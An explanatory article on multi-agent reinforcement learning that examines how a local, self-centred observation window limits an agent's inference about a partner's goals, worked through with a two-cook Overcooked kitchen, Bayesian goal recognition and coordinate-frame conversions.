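# How Local, Self-Centred Observation Limits Inference About Other Agents' Intentions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

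## Partial views, intentions and the formal setting

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. At each time step, an agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and it sometimes receives a reward, a number that training pushes it to increase. In many of these environments, an agent observes only a small window around itself, which often leaves out the other agents and their surroundings. This makes it hard for the agent to work out what the others are trying to do, which it frequently needs to know to choose well.

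The running example is a kitchen of square cells where cooks A and B work with a pot, a supply of onions, a stack of dishes and a serving counter. It comes from Overcooked, a video game that researchers have turned into a test of cooperation. Under the rules in *VS-Bench* (2025), a set of tests for models that handle images and text, a soup needs three onions and five time steps of cooking, and then a cook has to put it on a dish and carry it to the counter. Both cooks see the whole room in the original research version. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) limits each cook's view to a set radius of cells. It also allows several ingredients and puts the current recipe on an indicator block that only a nearby cook can read.

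Suppose each cook sees only the five-by-five square of cells centred on itself. Two onions are in the pot and Cook A stands next to it. Cook B walks past empty-handed, heads left and leaves A's view. The onions and the dishes are both somewhere to the left. If B has gone for the third onion, A should fetch the dish, and vice versa. A wrong guess wastes a trip. A does not know where B is now, what is around B, or whether B can currently read the recipe.

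### The formal model

The general model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, defines it as a tuple, that is, an ordered list, with nine entries:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{N}$ | the agents | Cooks A and B |
| $\mathcal{S}$ | the states, each a complete description of the environment | the contents of every cell, what each cook holds, the cooking time, the recipe |
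| $\mathcal{A}_i$ | the actions open to agent $i$ | move, wait, pick up or put down |
| $\mathcal{O}_i$ | the observations agent $i$ can receive | every possible content of a five-by-five window |
| $\mathcal{T}$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | the rules of walking, carrying and cooking |
| $\mathcal{Z}$ | the observation function: the probability of each combination of observations, given the actions and the state they led to | one window per cook, cut out of the room |
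| $\mathcal{R}_i$ | the reward to agent $i$ | points for a delivered soup |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less | a soup now is worth more than a soup later |
| $b_0$ | the probabilities of the starting states | where the cooks begin and which recipe applies |

An observation function can be noisy, like a faulty sensor, but a local window on a grid normally has no noise, so the state determines the observation. All of the uncertainty comes from what the window leaves out. Two kitchens that look the same inside A's window give A the same observation, even if they differ everywhere else.

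Authors differ on whether agents observe each other's actions. The textbook chapter in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets this depend on the environment, whereas *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) assumes that each agent knows only its own actions. In the kitchen, A can see the effects of B's actions only while those effects are inside the window.

When all agents share one reward, so that $\mathcal{R}_i = \mathcal{R}$ for every $i$, the POSG is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. The kitchen is a Dec-POMDP because a delivery rewards both cooks equally. With a shared reward, some joint behaviour is best for all agents. With separate rewards, there are in general only equilibria, in which no agent can increase its own reward by changing its behaviour alone. The reward structure also affects what an agent has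 to infer. Cook A already knows what B is rewarded for and has to infer only which part of the work B has taken on. In a general POSG, an agent may not even know what the others are rewarded for.

An agent's history is the sequence of its own observations and actions up to the present:

$$h_i^t = (o_i^0, a_i^0, o_i^1, a_i^1, \ldots, o_i^t)$$

Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history. Some researchers use policies that depend only on the latest observation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, calls these reactive and warns that they can be arbitrarily worse than policies that can use the history. Once B has left the window, a reactive Cook A acts as if B had never walked by.

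Policies usually retain information about the past through a recurrent network. The network carries a fixed-size list of numbers $m$ from step to step and updates it with each new observation, $m_i^t = f(m_i^{t-1}, a_i^{t-1}, o_i^t)$, and the policy then chooses an action from $m_i^t$. Nothing guarantees that this summary contains the useful facts. The network learns to keep a fact such as "B went left with empty hands" only if keeping such information improved performance during training.

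A belief is a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, given its history. De La Fuente, Noguer i Alonso and Casadellà (2024), in *Game Theory and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it for the state as $b_i(s) = P(s \mid h_i)$. Just after B disappears, A's belief about B's position should be concentrated on a few cells beyond the edge of the window. It spreads with every step, but unevenly, because A can rule out the cells it can see whenever B does not reappear. To compute this belief, A also needs some assumption about how B behaves, since B's actions change both B's position and the kitchen.

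For a single agent alone in its environment, this belief is a sufficient summary of the past. Garrido-Merchán explains why it stops being sufficient when there are two. Suppose A somehow learned the complete present state, with B standing empty-handed at the far left counter. What B does next may still depend on whether B passed the recipe indicator twenty steps ago, and that is a fact about B's history, which the present state need not record. So A needs a joint belief over the state and B's history. B's actions may in turn depend on what B believes about A's history, and so on without end, and in general no finite summary does the job. (If B were reactive and A knew B's policy, a belief over the state would do after all. The trouble comes from partners with memories.)

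Finding an optimal policy for one agent with partial observations over a fixed number of steps is already a PSPACE problem, for which the known methods take roughly exponential time. For a Dec-POMDP, Amato describes the time required as essentially doubly exponential. These are worst cases, and learning algorithms do not seek exact solutions, but this difficulty is why almost all methods used in practice are approximate.

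### Position, next action, intention, policy

Cook A might want to know at least four things about Cook B, and the literature does not always distinguish them. B's position is part of the state. B's next action is the move B makes in the coming time step. B's intention is the goal or subtask B is pursuing, such as fetching the third onion. B's policy is the whole rule $\pi_B$, which covers every history B could have, including ones that never occur.

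The POSG tuple has no symbol for intention, so a researcher who wants to study intentions has to add them, for instance by assigning each agent a target or by labelling stretches of behaviour with subtasks. A trained network may contain nothing that corresponds closely to such a label. In that case, the intention is only a description of the network's behaviour, and it may fit well or badly.

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent broadly, as a function that takes some of the observed interaction and returns a prediction about a property of interest. That property may be the other agent's actions, its goals and plans, its beliefs, or its general type of behaviour. The survey covers separate families of methods for predicting these properties. Predicted actions can be used directly in planning, while classifying the other agent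 as "aggressive" helps the modelling agent choose a strategy prepared for aggressive opponents. The survey also assumes that the modelling agent has some way to tell which actions the other took, which may not be true if it has a small observation window.

A good score on one of the four does not imply progress on the next. In the kitchen, A may know exactly where B is, say halfway along the left wall, and still not know whether B will go up, go down or wait. A may also predict B's next action well without knowing B's intention. Suppose the routes to the onions and to the dishes share their first four steps, all to the left, and part at the fifth. A predictor that always answers "left" is then right four times out of five on either errand, but A cannot tell from its predictions which errand B is on. Even if A knows that B is after the third onion, A cannot infer much from that about B's policy,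 such as what B would do if A blocked the way or the recipe changed.

An agent can know another's intention and policy and still be unable to predict its action reliably. In a two-rescuer problem from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and each rescuer receives a private signal that is correct 80% of the time. The rescuers share a score of 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they receive a penalty if they split up. Suppose both follow their own signals and both know this. Each then knows the other's intention and entire policy. Yet a rescuer whose signal indicates the left door can assign a probability of only 0.68 ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$) to the partner also going left, because the partner's signal is hidden.

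The loss from not seeing each other's signals depends on the penalty for splitting up. A planner who saw both signals would average 6.0 points. With a penalty of 2 points, two rescuers who follow their own signals average 5.36. With a penalty of 20, following the signals averages −0.4, and the best they can do is ignore the signals and always take the same door, which averages 0. Two agents with the same goal can therefore get no benefit from their information, because neither sees what the other has seen.

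### Hidden cells and shifted coordinates

An egocentric observation is laid out around the observing agent, usually as a window that moves with the agent and often turns with it. An allocentric observation is laid out in fixed world coordinates, whether or not parts of it are hidden. Usage varies. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (2022), which studies simulated pedestrians, reserves "egocentric" for views that turn with the agent and calls views that only move with it "relative".

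Most egocentric views in practice do two things at once. They hide part of the world, and they rename the part that remains. Write $s(c)$ for the contents of cell $c$, $p$ for the agent's own cell and $r$ for the radius of its view. Then

$$o_{\text{world}} = \{(c,\; s(c)) : |c - p| \le r\}, \qquad o_{\text{ego}} = \{(c - p,\; s(c)) : |c - p| \le r\}.$$

The condition after the colon hides cells, and the subtraction $c - p$ renames them. Either can occur without the other. In *Rotation, Translation, and Cropping for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ye, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) make the same separation for single-player arcade games, treating centring the picture on the player, turning it and cropping it as three operations. Of the three, they connect cropping with missing information. An agent that knows its own position and heading can undo a shift or a turn of coordinates, but it cannot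 recover a cropped cell from the present view alone.

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*, separated the effect of centring the view on the agent from the effect of hiding part of the room. Their agent, alone in a nine-by-nine room, had to put a named object on a bed, and the test used objects it had never put there in training. With a fixed view of the whole room, it succeeded in 40% of test trials. A five-by-five window centred on the agent raised this to 60%. A centred window twice the size of the room, which hid nothing, gave 64%, not significantly different from the small window. The benefit therefore came from centring, and hiding cells made no detectable contribution. There was no second agent, so the result does not bear directly on intentions. But because centring alone can raise the score, a good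 score with an egocentric view is not evidence that the hidden cells were unimportant.

The reverse case hides cells but keeps coordinates fixed. Gessler and colleagues did this by pasting each cook's local view into an otherwise empty map of the whole kitchen, so the cook could tell where in the room it stood. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, instead used a crop centred on the cook. They tested zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training, by pairing cooks from separate training runs. One existing training method averaged 116.8 points in this test, against the 47 that Gessler and colleagues had reported for it. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the gain to the crop, because their agents formed habits tied to particular places in the room when given the map. They caution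 against comparing the two scores directly, and their network and input format also differed. Still, the change of frame is a plausible cause of much of the gap, and it didn't let the cooks see any more of the kitchen.

### Training with more than the agent will have

Many of the algorithms in this field split learning between two networks. The actor is the policy itself, which chooses actions. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and training uses that estimate to adjust the actor; once training is over, the agent acts without it. The critic can therefore draw on privileged information, meaning information that the deployed agent will not have, such as the other cook's observations or the full state of the kitchen. This is the commonest form of centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which agents train with information from everyone and then act on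 their local observations only. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined CTDE formally, and counts as CTDE any use in learning of information that is absent in execution. In the basic version, the actor of agent $i$ moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\right],$$

where the critic $Q$ takes the histories $\mathbf{h}$ and actions $\mathbf{a}$ of all the agents, while the policy $\pi_i$ takes only the agent's own history. The critic can thus register that A's trip for an onion was wasted because B was already carrying one. The actor that learns from this still has to choose without seeing B.

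### The test environments

Six families of environments supply most of the evidence.

- In the Multi-Particle Environments, simple round agents move on an open plane among landmarks, which they have to reach, cover or defend.
- In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), each agent commands one unit in a battle from the game StarCraft II and sees only what is within that unit's sight range.
- Overcooked is the kitchen, fully visible in the original and with a limited view radius in OvercookedV2.
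- Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and have a limited supply of hints.
- In Level-Based Foraging, agents walk across a grid to collect food, some of which they can pick up only by acting together.
- Melting Pot is a suite of games for two to sixteen players, cooperative and competitive, which tests trained agents among unfamiliar ones.

Gessler and colleagues point out that a restricted view does not by itself make an environment a test of inference. Several of these environments also come in fully visible versions.

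Melting Pot has the most clearly specified egocentric window of the six. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives each agent a view of 11 by 11 cells, drawn at 8 by 8 pixels per cell, so the network receives an 88 by 88 pixel colour image. The agent sees nine rows ahead, one row behind and five columns to either side, and the window turns with the agent. If another player is seven cells straight ahead and the agent makes a quarter turn, that player is now seven cells to the side and out of view, although neither has changed cells.

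## How a local view weakens inference about another agent's goal

Different goals make different actions likely, so an observer can reason backwards from what an agent does to what it is after. Researchers call this goal recognition, and most methods for it are some version of Bayes' rule. For a goal $g$ and an action $a$ observed in state $s$,

$$P(g \mid a, s) = \frac{P(a \mid g, s)\,P(g)}{\sum_{g'} P(a \mid g', s)\,P(g')}.$$

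The prior $P(g)$ is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The likelihood $P(a \mid g, s)$ is how likely an agent with that goal would be to take the action, so the observer needs at least a rough model of how such an agent behaves. The left-hand side is the posterior.

To put numbers on this, rearrange the kitchen so that the onions are on the left and the dishes on the right. Cook A thinks Cook B equally likely to want either. B turns towards the side where it believes its goal lies with probability 0.8, and the other way with probability 0.2, perhaps to get around something. If A can see the whole room and B turns left, then

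$$P(\text{onions} \mid \text{left}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.8.$$

Two left turns in a row, if each is an independent choice, would raise this to 0.94.

For this calculation, A had to know which way B turned, where the two stations are, and where B believes they are. A small observation window can leave A without any one of these.

### Unseen actions, unseen surroundings, uncertain beliefs

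Suppose B turns outside A's window. A receives the same observation whether B went left or right, so the likelihood is the same for both goals and the posterior stays at 0.5. B's actions may still change things that A can see later. Albrecht and Stone note that in domains such as simulated robot soccer, agents cannot directly see which actions the others choose and have to infer them from changes in the environment. If A later walks past the onions and finds one missing, it learns part of what it missed, though perhaps too late to avoid an unnecessary trip.

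Now suppose A sees B turn left but cannot see the stations, and considers the layout above and its mirror image equally likely. B knows the real layout. Then

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{onions}) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5,$$

and the sum for dishes comes to 0.5 as well. The posterior is again 0.5, although A had a perfect view of B. A knows B's position, heading and latest action and has learned nothing about B's goal, so a cue that supplied B's position would not have helped.

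Drivers face the same problem. Hanna, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Goal Recognition in the Presence of Occluded Factors for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated four traffic scenes in which one car watches another whose behaviour depends on something the watching car cannot see. In one scene, the car ahead slows down because of a stopped vehicle around the corner. Drivers also slow down before turning off, and a method that considered only the possible goals became convinced of the wrong one. Hanna and colleagues' own method considers every combination of a goal $g$ and a possible hidden object $z$. It computes the cost $c^*(g,z)$ of the best route for that combination and the cost $c^+(g,z)$ of a route that starts with the observed behaviour and then continues as well as possible. The closer the two costs, the more plausible the combination:

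$$P(g, z \mid \text{observed}) \propto e^{\beta\,(c^*(g,z)\, -\, c^+(g,z))}\, P(g)\, P(z),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strictly the method expects drivers to be efficient. This method never settled on a wrong goal in the four scenes. It has a price, however. When Hanna and colleagues removed the hidden object from two of the scenes and changed the observed car's goal, the goal-only method was the more accurate one, because it wasted no probability on objects that were not there. The computation also grows quickly. Each combination needs two plans, and $k$ possible hiding places allow $2^k$ arrangements of hidden objects, so ten hiding places and two goals already require 4,096 plans for one observed car.

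Finally, suppose A sees both the turn and the stations, but someone may have swapped the stations while B was looking elsewhere. A gives a probability of 0.25 to B having them reversed. Then

$$P(\text{left} \mid \text{onions}) = 0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.65,$$

and the corresponding figure for dishes is 0.35, so the posterior for onions is 0.65. What costs A here is its own doubt, and not B's mistake as such. If A were certain that B had the stations reversed, a left turn would indicate dishes with a probability of 0.8, which is just as informative as before. Watching for longer helps only a little, because B's later turns follow from the same belief. However often B turns left, A's posterior for onions cannot rise above 0.75 until B reaches a station or A finds out what B has seen.

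People face this ambiguity too. In *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) showed participants videos of a simulated agent looking for either apples or pears. When the agent headed for a fruit and then turned away, some participants said it seemed not to have noticed a pear. An agent that walks past a pear may not want pears, or it may not have seen that one.

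The standard answer is to infer goal and belief together. In Bayesian inverse planning, which *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) uses, the observer scores each goal-belief pair by how well it predicts the other agent's actions so far. To do this, the observer needs some idea of what the other agent could see. *SpatialToM* (2026), a set of tests for spatial reasoning about other agents, treats reconstructing another agent's view as the foundation for attributing beliefs to it. One of its tasks is to identify which of four objects the other agent can see, given its position, its field of view and any obstructions. B's surroundings therefore matter to A because they determine both where B's possible goals lie and what B believes about them.

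### When not seeing the partner is evidence

The unseen turn left A's posterior at 0.5 only because A was equally likely to miss it under either goal. Often this is not the case. Suppose B has left the window, and the way back from the onions crosses A's view sooner than the way back from the dishes. B would reappear within the next few steps with a probability of 0.6 if it is fetching onions, and 0.3 if it is fetching a dish. The steps pass and B does not reappear. Then

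$$P(\text{onions} \mid \text{not seen}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.5}{0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5} \approx 0.36.$$

Had B reappeared, the posterior would have risen to 0.67.

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas et al., 2025) illustrates the same point with an observer who can place a single motion detector. If the detector is on a cell that lies on the way to both possible goals, the observer learns almost nothing from its signal, because it will almost certainly go off either way. If the cell lies on the way to only one goal, even silence is useful, because it makes the other goal more likely.

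To use such evidence, an observer has to track goal and position together. Let $x$ be the other agent's position and heading, $u_t$ the observer's own, and $j_t(x, g)$ the probability that the other agent is at $x$ and pursuing $g$. Zhang and colleagues' observer updates it at each step by

$$j_t(x, g) \propto P(o_t \mid x, u_t) \sum_{x'} P(x \mid x', g)\; j_{t-1}(x', g).$$

The sum moves every hypothesis forward by one step, predicting where B would be now if, for example, it were after onions. The factor in front then removes the hypotheses that contradict the new observation. When A sees nobody, these include every hypothesis that places B inside the visible part of the window. Summing $j_t$ over all positions gives the belief about B's goal.

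Zhang and colleagues compared this update with a recogniser that treats steps without a sighting as missing data. They gave both the same sequences of observations, so only the inference differed. The joint update did better on every grid and with every way of moving the observer that they tried. They attribute this mainly to its use of the steps on which the observer saw nothing.

### A limit that no amount of processing removes

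Let $G$ be the partner's goal, $T$ the full trajectory of the game (every state and every agent's actions) and $H$ Cook A's history. A's window cuts $H$ out of $T$. It follows that

$$I(G; H) \le I(G; T),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the average amount by which one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. It still holds with a noisy sensor, as long as the noise has nothing to do with the goal.

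In the kitchen, A starts with one bit of uncertainty about B's goal. Seeing B turn in a known layout removes 0.28 bits on average. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B has the stations reversed, seeing the same turn removes only 0.07 bits. With the probabilities above, watching for B's return also removes about 0.07 bits, roughly a quarter as much as seeing the turn in a known layout.

The same inequality applies to anything A later computes from its history. A larger network, or one trained to output beliefs, can use more of the information in $H$ but cannot add to it. The limit holds on average, so a single observation can still mislead. It also covers only what A learns during the game. If A knows from earlier games that B nearly always fetches onions, it starts with a better prior.

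In the extreme case, two goals produce identical visible behaviour. If $P(h \mid g_1) = P(h \mid g_2)$ for every history $h$ that A could have, then A's relative belief in the two goals never changes. Even with full visibility, an observer can face this problem temporarily. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) describes its test problems by their worst-case distinctiveness, which is the largest number of steps an optimal agent can take before an observer can tell which goal it has. In the paper's grid problems this was 5 steps out of 11, or 6 out of 9. The kitchen routes described earlier share their first four steps, so their value is 4. An observer who sees everything can tell the goals apart once the routes fork, but one whose window ends before the fork may never be able to.

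An observer that can influence another agent can try to make that agent's behaviour more revealing. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, study a leader who sees a follower only imperfectly and does not know which of several types it is. The leader offers extra rewards for certain actions in certain places to make the types respond differently, and weighs the cost of the rewards against the uncertainty they remove. In simulated grid worlds, the leader identified the follower's type more accurately and sooner than without incentives. Cook A cannot offer rewards, but it might achieve something similar by standing in the corridor that both routes share.

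### Memory and moving to look

Memory preserves facts such as B's empty hands, and it can also make an earlier observation useful. When A saw B turn left without knowing the layout, A's posterior stayed at 0.5, but A learned that if B wants onions, the onions are probably on the left. If A later sees that the onions are on the left, remembering the turn raises the probability that B wants onions to 0.8. An agent that discarded the turn because it was uninformative at the time remains at 0.5.

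An observer's movements affect what it gets to see. Zhang and colleagues placed an observer and an actor on grids of 10 by 10 or 20 by 20 cells with obstacles. The actor headed for one of three possible goals, and its path took account of private costs, so it could look inefficient from outside. The observer saw the five-by-five area in front of it, except where obstacles blocked its view. It succeeded if it gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the time the actor arrived. An observer that moved at random and learned only from sightings succeeded in 12% to 28% of cases, depending on the grid and the starting distance. One that searched for the actor and then followed it succeeded in 16% to 66%, and one that used the joint update and always walked towards the actor's most likely position succeeded in 60% to 82%.

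When the actor started ten cells away and out of view on the large grid, following gave 16% and walking towards the most likely position gave 60%. A planner that simulated the consequences of its own moves reached only 30%, although it used the same joint update. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the planner did not look far enough ahead, since it searched only about four steps deep on average on the large grids, and informative sightings were rare.

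These results overstate the benefit of going to look, because the observer in this experiment had no other task, could walk through obstacles, knew the three candidate goals and watched an actor that ignored it. In the kitchen, looking for B takes A away from the soup, and B may change its plans when A turns up.

### Beliefs about beliefs

So far, A has reasoned about what B believes about the kitchen, but B is also guessing what A will do. If B thinks A is going for the onion, B will fetch the dish, even if it would otherwise have preferred something else. To interpret B's movements, A may therefore need to know what B thinks A will do, which depends in part on what B thinks A thinks, and so on.

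The number of possible nested beliefs grows quickly, even for a single yes-or-no fact. If B's goal has two possible values, A's belief about it is a single probability. Rounded to the nearest tenth, that probability can take 11 values. B's belief about A's belief assigns probabilities to those 11 possibilities, and if B also works in tenths, it can do so in 184,756 ways. A's belief about B's belief must then assign probabilities to all 184,756 possibilities. Fukuchi and colleagues' fruit world, reduced to a grid of 7 by 25 cells, allows 226,517,550 arrangements of its two apples and two pears even without nested beliefs.

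In practice, researchers limit how many levels of nested belief an agent models. *Emergence of Theory of Mind Collaboration in Multiagent Systems* (Yuan, Fu and colleagues, 2019) gives each agent a belief about its partner's private goal and one estimate of what the partner believes about the agent's own goal. The agent uses this estimate to choose, among equally useful actions, the one that makes its goal clearer to the partner. It stores a single estimate rather than a distribution over possible beliefs, on the grounds that Bayesian updating is deterministic, so anyone who knows what the partner saw and how it updates can calculate what it now believes. This was reasonable in their games, where both agents saw the physical state and each other's actions. It is much less reasonable when each agent sees only a small window, because A does not know what B has seen. Yuan and colleagues note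 that an observation model could be added for such cases, but their experiments do not include one.

Fukuchi and colleagues studied a case where an agent and its observer see different things. Their agent estimates which goal a human observer would attribute to it, taking into account that the observer sees only the middle of the field. When the agent headed straight for a fruit in plain view, its estimates agreed closely with the judgements of nine participants (a correlation of 0.90). When it first headed for one fruit and then turned away, the agreement was much weaker (0.46). In the most instructive case, the agent walked out of view towards an apple and calculated that an observer could not tell what it was after. Three participants nevertheless leaned towards a pear. One explained that an apple was already visible in the middle of the field, so whatever lay out of view was more likely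 to be a pear. This reasoning was sound but led to the wrong answer, and the agent could not have anticipated it because it had never seen the apple in the middle.

Reasoning more deeply does not always help either. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, paired language-model agents that reasoned to different depths. An agent of order 0 treats its partner as part of the environment, one of order 1 expects a partner of order 0, and one of order 2 expects a partner of order 1. In their Overcooked task, pairs whose orders differed by exactly one finished in 44 to 51 steps on average. All other pairs averaged between 84 and 100 steps, where 100 was the time limit. Two agents of order 1 did badly (96 steps) because each adapted to the other while expecting the other not to adapt, like two people in a corridor who keep stepping aside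 in the same direction. Both agents could see the whole kitchen, so hidden cells did not cause the problem. Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that keeps count of which order has best predicted its partner's actions and adapts to that order. A small window would also make this harder, since the agent has to see those actions to keep count.

### Experiments that delete observations

Much of the experimental work on goal recognition with missing information uses a simpler set-up than a local window. Researchers record an agent's whole route to its goal, delete some of the steps and give the rest to a recogniser. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "partial observability" means something different here than in partially observable decision processes. The recogniser receives an accurate but incomplete list of actions, in the right order.

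Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, used three domains: stacking blocks, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and walking on a grid. Each had ten problems with four candidate goals, which they chose to be easy to confuse. Their recogniser first learns, for each candidate goal, how good every action is in every state. It then picks the goal whose learned behaviour is closest to the observed steps. They compared it with an older recogniser by Ramírez and Geffner, which calls a planning program for every candidate goal. The table gives accuracy for the best-performing version of the learned recogniser, then for the planning-based one.

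| Steps left after random deletion | Blocks | Hanoi | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 / 0.96 | 1.00 / 0.78 | 1.00 / 0.90 |
| 70% | 1.00 / 0.94 | 0.90 / 0.72 | 0.95 / 0.92 |
| 50% | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.72 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| 30% | 0.95 / 0.74 | 0.95 / 0.68 | 0.95 / 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.90 / 0.44 | 0.95 / 0.50 | 0.90 / 0.72 |

The accuracy scores overstate how often the recogniser names the right goal, because Amado and colleagues also give credit for every wrong goal it rejects. With four candidates, a recogniser that always names one wrong goal still scores 0.5, and random guessing scores 0.625. The learned recogniser's accuracy of 0.90 means that it named the right goal in eight problems out of ten. Given 10% of the steps in the blocks domain, the planning-based recogniser included the true goal among its answers 90% of the time, but its precision was only 0.25, because it often could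 not separate the candidates and returned several.

Eight or nine out of ten is still remarkable when the routes average only 8 to 12 steps, so that 10% is about one step. This is probably because each surviving step comes with the complete state. A half-built stack of blocks, for example, shows the combined effect of all the deleted steps before it. An agent with a small window does not get the complete state. Amado and colleagues also tested a version that received the actions without the states. On the grid, its accuracy averaged 0.54 and its precision 0.23, no better than guessing. This resembles the case of the cook who sees a left turn without knowing where anything is, although the version failed partly because of how crudely it filled in the missing states.

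Newer recognisers need fewer steps in some problems. Nageris and colleagues replaced the table of learned values with neural networks that work from images of the grid. Given 10% of the steps, their method was right every time in a problem with two goals and an open floor, where Amado and colleagues' method had an accuracy of 0.70. In a problem with lava to avoid, its accuracy was 0.73, and the older planning-based recogniser did better. Given 50% or more of the steps, all three methods were right every time. *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (2026) instead tests its recogniser on plans revealed from the beginning. On a standard benchmark with plans of about ten actions, the true goal was among the recogniser's top three guesses in 65% of cases after the first tenth of the plan, against 30% for the baseline. After three tenths, both reached 100%, since most of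 the plans diverge after a few actions.

These results may not fully carry over to a local window, because random deletion can leave more evidence about the goal than an obstacle that always hides the same region. For example, two eight-step routes might share the first four steps and differ in the last four. If a researcher deletes each step with a probability of 70%, at least one of the four informative steps survives in 76% of cases. Even with 90% deletion, at least one survives in 34% of cases. A wall in front of the last four cells hides only half of the route, but it always hides all the informative steps. Conversely, a window that covers just the fork shows very little of the route but gives the observer all the information it needs. Random deletion also removes a source of evidence that a fixed window can provide, since a partner's absence from the window can be evidence about its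 goal, while a randomly missing step is not.

*Verifiable Goal Recognition for Autonomous Driving with Occlusions* (2022) comes closer to the real problem. It uses drone recordings of traffic at junctions and roundabouts and calculates, for each car, which areas buildings and other vehicles block from its view. Its recogniser uses decision trees that can check whether a piece of information is missing before relying on it. The probability it gave to the true goal was close to that of a version with access to everything hidden. However, every car whose goal it judged was in view at that moment, and the obstacles hid the car's surroundings and parts of its past. Hidden information mattered most at a roundabout with four exits. Drivers there rarely left by the road they had come from, so a recogniser that could not use a car's entry point did much worse. The most accurate method overall was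 a recurrent network, possibly because it received the whole sequence of past observations while the decision trees received only the current ones.

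## Self-centred and world-centred coordinates

A sequence of past observations is useful only if an agent can work out how they relate to each other. An egocentric view makes this harder because the agent has to separate its own movement from changes in the world.

### Converting a sighting

The first coordinate of a cell increases to the east and the second to the north. Cook A stands at $(3,4)$ and sees Cook B two cells ahead and one to the right. The same view corresponds to different positions for B, depending on which way A faces. If A faces east, "ahead" means east and "right" means south, so B is at $(3+2,\, 4-1) = (5,3)$. If A faces north, "ahead" means north and "right" means east, so B is at $(3+1,\, 4+2) = (4,6)$.

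In general, take an observer at $p$ whose heading is $\varphi$, measured anticlockwise from east. An object $f$ cells ahead and $l$ cells to the left is at

$$q = p + R(\varphi)\begin{pmatrix} f \\ l \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}.$$

One cell to the right is $l = -1$. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses the reverse of this transformation, which subtracts the observer's position and then undoes the rotation due to its heading, giving $R(-\varphi)(q - p)$.

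A needs its own position and heading to convert a sighting. An error in A's position shifts its estimate of B's position by the same amount, while an error in heading shifts the estimate more the further away B is. If A faces north but its recorded heading is east, it places B more than three cells from B's actual position. Some experiments add a sensor that gives the agent its position. Without one, A can use its starting cell and heading as the origin of a private map and update its position after every move, provided it can detect when a wall or another cook has blocked it.

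### Remembering places and combining sightings

Suppose A sees B at $(5,3)$ while facing east, and then turns north. If B has not moved, it is now one cell behind A and two to the right. If A remembers positions in egocentric coordinates, it must recalculate all of them whenever it moves or turns. In world coordinates, the remembered positions stay valid, and A has to update only its own.

The same problem affects movement, which is often the best evidence about a goal. Derstroff and colleagues illustrate this with Tag, a game in which an agent chases a target among moving distractors. In coordinates that move and turn with the agent, even fixed landmarks appear to move, and a target heading almost straight for the agent appears to be heading past it. Cook A therefore has to subtract its own movement before it can use B's movement to infer whether B is after onions or dishes.

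In a fixed frame, comparing two successive observations cell by cell shows what has changed. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, use such comparisons in a game where two agents compete for food and cannot see beyond a set radius. Their agent receives a map in world coordinates with the unseen cells blanked out, along with the difference from the previous map. A negative difference can mean that the opponent has just left the visible area. A network uses a series of these maps to predict the probability that the opponent is heading for each cell. The agent's policy receives this prediction as another layer of the map, so the likely destination lines up with the walls and the food.

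An agent also has to recognise a place when it returns from another direction. *Space is a latent sequence* (2022) tested a model that builds a map from a stream of observations and actions. In a room of seven by seven cells, the allocentric version of the task had 9 distinct observations and the egocentric version had 117, because the same place looks different from each heading. The model learned the correct layout in both versions, but in the egocentric one it stored every place four times, once per heading. A cook with such a map would have to link each place's four entries before it could use what it learned facing north, such as the location of a dish, when it returned facing south.

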